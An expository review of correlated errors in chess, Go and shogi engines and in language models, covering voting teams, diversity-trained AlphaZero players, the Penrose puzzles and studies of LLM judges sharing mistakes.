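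Among known chess engine errors, the misjudged fortress is probably the most similar to KataGo's misjudged ring. In both cases, the engine misevaluates a whole type of position, and search does little to correct it. But an opponent who builds a fortress only gets a draw.

### The horizon effect

The horizon effect occurs when something decisive happens just after the search stops, whereas in a fortress nothing decisive ever happens. Suppose an engine searches six half-moves ahead, and its opponent can win a trapped bishop on the sixth. The engine can first offer a pawn that the opponent has to take, which uses up two half-moves. The loss of the bishop is now eight half-moves away, so the search doesn't reach it and the engine counts only the loss of the pawn. On its next turn, it may give up another pawn for the same reason.

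Stockfish now searches very far ahead. Martin and colleagues interviewed one strong player who could run it to a depth of 30 within seconds on a good computer. However, it doesn't search every line equally deeply, and search depth is particularly uneven in engines that use MCTS.

*Chess AI* (2021) gives the example of a composed puzzle in which White can force checkmate by starting with a knight check on f6. After searching 60 million positions, Leela had not found the mate and gave the knight move only a 4.9 per cent chance of winning. Its policy had given the move a probability of 7.4 per cent, compared with 15.8 per cent for a capture on e3. The search then spent 92.5 per cent of its effort on the capture and 7.4 per cent on the knight move. White also has to sacrifice a bishop on the third move while already behind in material, so the line looks bad until the search reaches the mate.

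Zhou and Riis found similar cases. In one, Leela's policy gave a probability of 50.4 per cent to a losing pawn move, although another pawn move wins. In another, it favoured a rook check over the first move of a forced mate. They say that alpha-beta search would typically find such a mate almost at once. All these tests used networks from 2022 or earlier, and newer ones may solve the same positions. The cause would remain, because Leela's search still depends on its policy to direct it to the right move.

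### Which errors are shared?

The table sorts the errors by engine and rates the evidence for each.

| Error | Stockfish | Leela | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different scores for equivalent positions | Yes | Yes | Strong, but the causes probably differ |
| Spoiling exceptional draws in simple endings, without search | Yes | Yes | Moderate, from one study of both engines |
| Mistakes when a pawn is under attack, without search | More | Fewer | Moderate, but clear in only one ending |
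| Misjudging fortresses and trapped pieces | Yes | Apparently less | Weak, from a few selected positions |
| Missing forced mates that the policy rates as unlikely | Apparently less | Yes | Weak, from a few selected positions and old networks |

Even when the two engines make the same kind of error, they may not make it on the same positions. Fluri et al. and Sadmine et al. both tested the two engines on the same positions, but they report only how often each engine failed, not how often both failed on the same position. Fluri et al. published their positions and scores, so somebody could calculate the error consistency.

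Some of the shared errors may also have passed from Leela to Stockfish through training data, since Stockfish 15, 15.1 and 16 all date from after 2021, when Stockfish's developers began to use Leela's games. The differences are harder to explain by shared data. If Leela recognises fortresses and Stockfish, which learned from Leela's scores, does not, then either Stockfish's small network could not learn to do so or the Leela networks that produced the data could not recognise them either. Testing Leela networks from different years on the tournament fortress would help decide between these explanations.

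## Do different engines correct each other's errors?

Different engines correct some of each other's errors. Groups of older Go and shogi programs that voted on moves have played better than their strongest members alone, and a team of deliberately varied AlphaZero players solves more hard chess puzzles than AlphaZero does. But a vote can't correct an error that most of the voters make, and it is often hard to tell which member of a team is right.

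### What a vote can fix

Suppose three players each choose a wrong move in 10 per cent of positions. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them err at once, which has a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The vote is therefore wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If the three players always err in the same positions, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, like each player alone. If exactly two of the three players err whenever any of them does, the vote is wrong 15 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single player.

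Real engines probably share some errors and not others. Suppose each of the three players errs in 10 per cent of positions. All three fail in the same 5 per cent, and their other errors are independent. Their majority vote then errs 5.8 per cent of the time. Adding players that share those failures would bring this rate closer to 5 per cent, but never below it.

Votes on moves can also split among more than two options, unlike votes on yes-or-no questions. Players who go wrong may choose different bad moves, so that no bad move wins. But if three of five players choose three different good moves and the other two choose the same blunder, the blunder wins.

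### Teams of Go programs

Marcolino, Jiang and Tambe (2013), in *Multi-agent Team Formation*, asked whether a team of different programs could outplay a team of copies of the strongest one. Copies don't always vote alike, because each starts its search from a different random seed, but they tend to fail in the same kinds of position. In an example from the paper, five imperfect players make up for each other's failures:

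| Player | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| B | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| C | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| D | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| E | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |

No player is right in more than three positions, but the majority is right in all four. A team of copies of player A would fail in position 2 however many it had. Marcolino and colleagues also proved that, when teams choose moves by simple vote, a diverse team can beat copies of the strongest player only if another player is better than the strongest one in at least one kind of position.

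The test used four Go programs, Fuego, GnuGo, Pachi and MoGo, and two weaker versions of Fuego. These programs predate AlphaGo and are far weaker than KataGo, and the games were on the small 9-by-9 board. Fuego was the strongest, but each weaker program was more likely than Fuego to find the best move in 17 to 26 of 100 test positions. The difference was statistically significant in 6 to 12 positions. The best move was defined as the one Fuego chose with 50 times its usual thinking time, so the test may have missed positions where Fuego goes wrong however long it thinks.

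Each team then played 1,000 games against Fuego. With Fuego's opening database, the team of six different programs did about 7 per cent better than six copies of Fuego. Without the database, the difference was not statistically significant. The diverse team did better than a single Fuego in both cases, but copies of Fuego can also gain from voting, so the evidence that variety itself helped is fairly weak.

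*Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win* (Jiang, Marcolino and colleagues, 2014) later presented a mathematical model with two sources of error, each program's own bias and the randomness in its search. A vote among copies of one program can average out the randomness but not the bias, while a vote among different programs can reduce both if their biases differ.

### Shogi by majority vote

In October 2010, a shogi system called Akara beat Ichiyo Shimizu, one of the top female players. It was the first machine to beat a shogi professional in a public game. As Hoki, Yokoyama and colleagues (2013) describe in *A System-Design Outline of the Distributed-Shogi-System Akara 2010*, it chose moves by a majority vote of four existing programs. They tested the vote and the separate programs in 1,000 games each, with one of the four, Gekisashi, as the opponent:

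| Player | Games won against Gekisashi |
|---|---|
| Vote of all four | 73% |
| Bonanza | 62% |
| Gekisashi | 50% (by definition) |
| YSS | 37% |
| GPS Shogi | 36% |

The vote was about 90 Elo points stronger than Bonanza, even though two of the voters were much weaker than Bonanza. Each player had only four seconds per move.

Some of this gain may have come from the extra computing power used to run four programs rather than from their variety. In a separate test, GPS Shogi running on eight computers won more than 70 per cent of its games against a single copy. Ito, Obata and colleagues studied the same voting method and found that three well-known programs voting together were stronger than any of them alone. But voting also worked with randomized versions of a single program, so a gain from voting doesn't prove that different programs are correcting each other's lasting weaknesses.

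Hoki and colleagues also thought voting would make it hard for a human opponent to exploit a known weakness in one program, but only if the other programs did not have the same weakness. Akara halved its thinking time when all the programs voted for the same move, and thought for up to twice as long as usual when they all disagreed. This saves time on easy moves, but the system would also play a shared mistake faster.

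### Training AlphaZero players to differ

The Go and shogi teams combined programs that already existed. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy and colleagues at DeepMind instead trained ten AlphaZero players to play chess differently from one another. All ten share one network, which receives an extra input that specifies which player it should be. Together they played as many training games as the ordinary AlphaZero they were compared with.

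Each player's style is a long list of averages, showing how often each type of piece stands on each square and how long the player keeps the right to castle. During training, nine of the players received a reward for differing from the teammate with the most similar style:

reward = (1 − (d / t)³) × φ · (ψ − ψ′)

Here φ describes the current board, ψ is the player's average, ψ′ is the teammate's, d is the distance between the two averages and t is a target distance. If a player's knight stands on f5 more often than the teammate's, a board with a knight on f5 adds to the reward, which pushes the two styles further apart. At half the target distance, the multiplier is 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. It falls to zero at the target and becomes negative beyond it, which pulls the styles back together. These players trained on a weighted sum of this reward and the game's result, so that they would not become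 different by playing badly. The tenth, called player 0, trained only to win.

The players developed different habits. One often put a bishop on g2, and another castled later than the rest. Across 3,233 opening positions, the team chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position with 400 visits, the amount of search used in training. With 100,000 visits, the average fell to 1.65. This may be because more search leads all the players to the same good moves, or because the training created variety mainly at 400 visits.

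The reward encourages players to put their pieces on different squares, not to make different mistakes. Zahavy and colleagues used puzzles to test whether the players also avoid each other's mistakes.

### Hard puzzles and the Penrose position

The best-known puzzle in the tests is a chess position that the physicist Roger Penrose proposed as a way to study the human brain. Black is far ahead in material, but its queen and rooks are stuck behind pawns and all its bishops move on dark squares. White can draw by keeping its king on light squares. A person can see this quickly, but an engine that scores positions by material may rate this one as winning for Black.

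The Penrose set contains 53 positions, including fortresses and many variations on two of Penrose's puzzles. To solve one, a player must estimate its value correctly after searching, while the other sets mostly require finding good moves. The table gives the results with 100 million visits per position. "Chosen player" is the one an automatic rule picked from the team of ten, and "any player" counts a puzzle as solved if at least one of the ten solved it.

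| Puzzle set | AlphaZero, % | Player 0, % | Chosen player, % | Any player, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge (15 puzzles) | 30.0 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 53.3 |
| Penrose (53) | 45.3 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 |
| Hard Talkchess (about 200) | 66.0 | 68.4 | 77.6 | 84.2 |
| Lichess (about 500) | 93.7 | 96.1 | 97.8 | 98.6 |
| Strategic Test Suite (about 1,000) | 97.0 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 99.4 |

At least one player solved each of the two original Penrose puzzles without training on them. On the whole Penrose set, though, the team solved only about five more positions than AlphaZero, even when one correct player was enough to count a position as solved. Choosing among the players automatically did no better than player 0. The clearest gain from choosing was on Hard Talkchess, a collection of positions that computer-chess enthusiasts had found difficult for engines.

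The rule for choosing a player is to take those whose searches give value estimates close to the highest, then pick the one with the lowest estimate among them, to guard against overconfidence. Ten separate searches take ten times as much computing as one. Zahavy and colleagues tried to reduce this by choosing a player before the search, but the results were no better than player 0's. Switching between players within one search did not work well either.

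A team of ten players could solve more puzzles than one player just because it has ten chances to get lucky. To allow for this, Zahavy and colleagues gave the best player several attempts at the Lichess puzzles with different random seeds. A team of different players still solved more puzzles than that player did in the same number of attempts, which is good evidence that the differences between players helped.

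Three AlphaZeros trained from different random starts also solved more puzzles together than one did alone, so even engines with the same design and training method fail on somewhat different puzzles. The varied teams from three training runs solved even more, but they had 15 players in total, compared with three ordinary AlphaZeros.

### How much depended on choosing well?

Choosing among players also helped in full games. Each of the ten players met AlphaZero from 74 opening positions, with 400 visits per move. The openings clearly favored one side, to limit draws, and each player took both sides. Player 0 was 29.6 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero, and the others were 21 to 29 points stronger. Choosing a player for each opening raised the lead to 50.3 points.

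For each opening, the researchers selected the player with the best record in other games from that opening against the same AlphaZero. Player 0 alone would have provided about 30 of the 50 points, and the other 20 or so depended on having these records. They might not help as much with a new opponent or an unfamiliar opening. Choosing the best player with full hindsight would have raised the lead only to 60.3 points, so the selection captured most of the available gain.

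Marcolino and colleagues had found something similar in simulations. They gave invented players different abilities in ten kinds of position and had teams of four vote on moves. Breaking ties at random gave teams an average strength of 0.56, on a scale where a perfect player would score about 1. Favouring the strongest player overall raised this to 0.61, and favouring the strongest player for that kind of position raised it to 0.74. Variety therefore helped much more when the best player for each kind of position was known, but their programs had no way to determine this during a real game of Go.

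### A flaw that every member has

Neither voting nor choosing helps if no engine on the team is right. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all misjudge rings, so a vote among them probably would too. The vote might still protect them against the original adversary, which depends heavily on KataGo's exact replies. But an adversary trained against the vote, or a person who understands the cyclic attack, could look for positions where all three go wrong. No published experiment seems to have tested such an attack. Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero might gain more from working together, since Leela seems better at handling fortresses and Stockfish at finding forced mates.

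Players trained to differ might avoid a shared flaw if some of them encountered the critical positions in training. In the chess puzzle experiments, a quickly trained AlphaZero's success rate on the Penrose set rose from 4 to 96 per cent when it started half of its self-play games from puzzle positions, without being told the solutions. After training on some positions from the set, it solved 15 of 17 others, many of them variations on the same puzzles. But when the researchers held back the original Penrose position and all its variations, it solved only 2 of 17. AlphaZero can evidently learn such positions, but like KataGo with rings, it improves mainly on positions that closely resemble those it has seen.

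Training each player against a population of opponents might expose it to more of these positions. Zahavy and colleagues compared six ways of choosing opponents in chess, including ordinary self-play. Some of these used PSRO, a method in which each player trains against a weighted mixture of the others. None had a clear advantage on the puzzles. One explanation they give is that chess is largely transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A usually beats C. A player that can beat the strongest opponent therefore has little to learn from the rest.

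This result may not apply to Go, where the cyclic attack breaks that pattern. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats novices and novices beat the adversary. By training against a population that included such an adversary, KataGo could learn something it would not learn from playing itself.

Tseng and colleagues name two promising defences, PSRO and the population training used for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, but they did not try either in Go. The nearest thing they tried was a nine-round arms race, but all its adversaries used rings, so it did not show what a more varied population could do.

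### Correlated errors in language models

Researchers have studied shared errors much more systematically in language models, the programs behind chatbots, than in game engines. Shared errors matter in practice because developers use language models to judge other models' answers and to produce training data, which Goel and colleagues call AI oversight. A model that makes the same mistakes as the one it is judging is likely to miss them.

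Their measure of similarity adapts error consistency to multiple-choice questions. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that two models give to each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. If the models give the right option average probabilities of a and b, and each question has n options, then

expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (n − 1)

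similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If a and b are both 0.7 on four-option questions, the two models' expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09 / 3, or 0.52. If their actual agreement is 0.64, their similarity is (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.25.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They also had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. This was partly because better models deserve better scores, but some correlation remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, compared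 with 67 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In a set of 71 models, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if wrong answers were random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One pair of models from different companies chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8 per cent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A chess programmer would probably suspect copying, as people did when Dailey's tool found engines with very similar moves.

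### How many independent votes?

Several papers from 2026 calculate how many independent voters a panel of language models is worth. If K voters are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then

effective number of voters = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

As K grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so adding voters soon stops helping. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, so they were worth only 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5 per cent of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that, for rough numerical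 estimates by small models, 30 answers from different models were worth only 1.65 independent ones.

As a result, voting has often done little to improve accuracy. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three judges was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, which the paper treats as knowledge that the group has but cannot use. This figure may overstate the group's knowledge, because 15 random guessers would include a right answer to a four-option question almost 99 per cent of the time.

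*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) suggests adjusting the number of votes needed for a decision. If wrongly accepting an answer is worse than wrongly rejecting one, a panel can require more than a simple majority. This can reduce the harm from errors, but the panel will still accept a wrong answer if every member votes for it.

Not every study finds that better models become more alike. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) finds that when models write computer code, stronger models' failures are more distinct from those of other models. For their baseline, Kim and colleagues assume that random errors would be spread evenly over the wrong options, but unrelated models can choose the same tempting wrong answer. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the apparent excess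 of agreement can almost disappear with a different baseline or a different selection of models and questions. Match rates in chess also depend on these choices.

### Differences between games and language models

Language models probably share errors for different reasons than game engines do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping internet text, similar training from human feedback and similar architectures as causes. Overlapping data can't explain the flaw that KataGo and ELF OpenGo share. The correlations may also exaggerate how similar the language models are. If an event with a 50 per cent chance happens, all forecasters who correctly gave it 50 per cent have the same error, even if they worked independently. Engines' errors in judging chess or Go positions don't include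 this kind of shared bad luck, because each position has a fixed result under perfect play.

The two fields also look for errors differently. Most of the language-model studies use fixed sets of questions that the models get wrong fairly often. Researchers found the cyclic attack only by training an adversary to look for a weakness. Two engines could therefore have almost unrelated errors in normal games and still lose to the same strategy. An engine's errors also depend on how much time it has to search before it moves.

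Engine researchers have no equivalent of the large comparisons by Goel and Kim, so it is unknown whether engines also make more similar mistakes as they get stronger. Chess endgames would be a good test, because tablebases identify every mistake.
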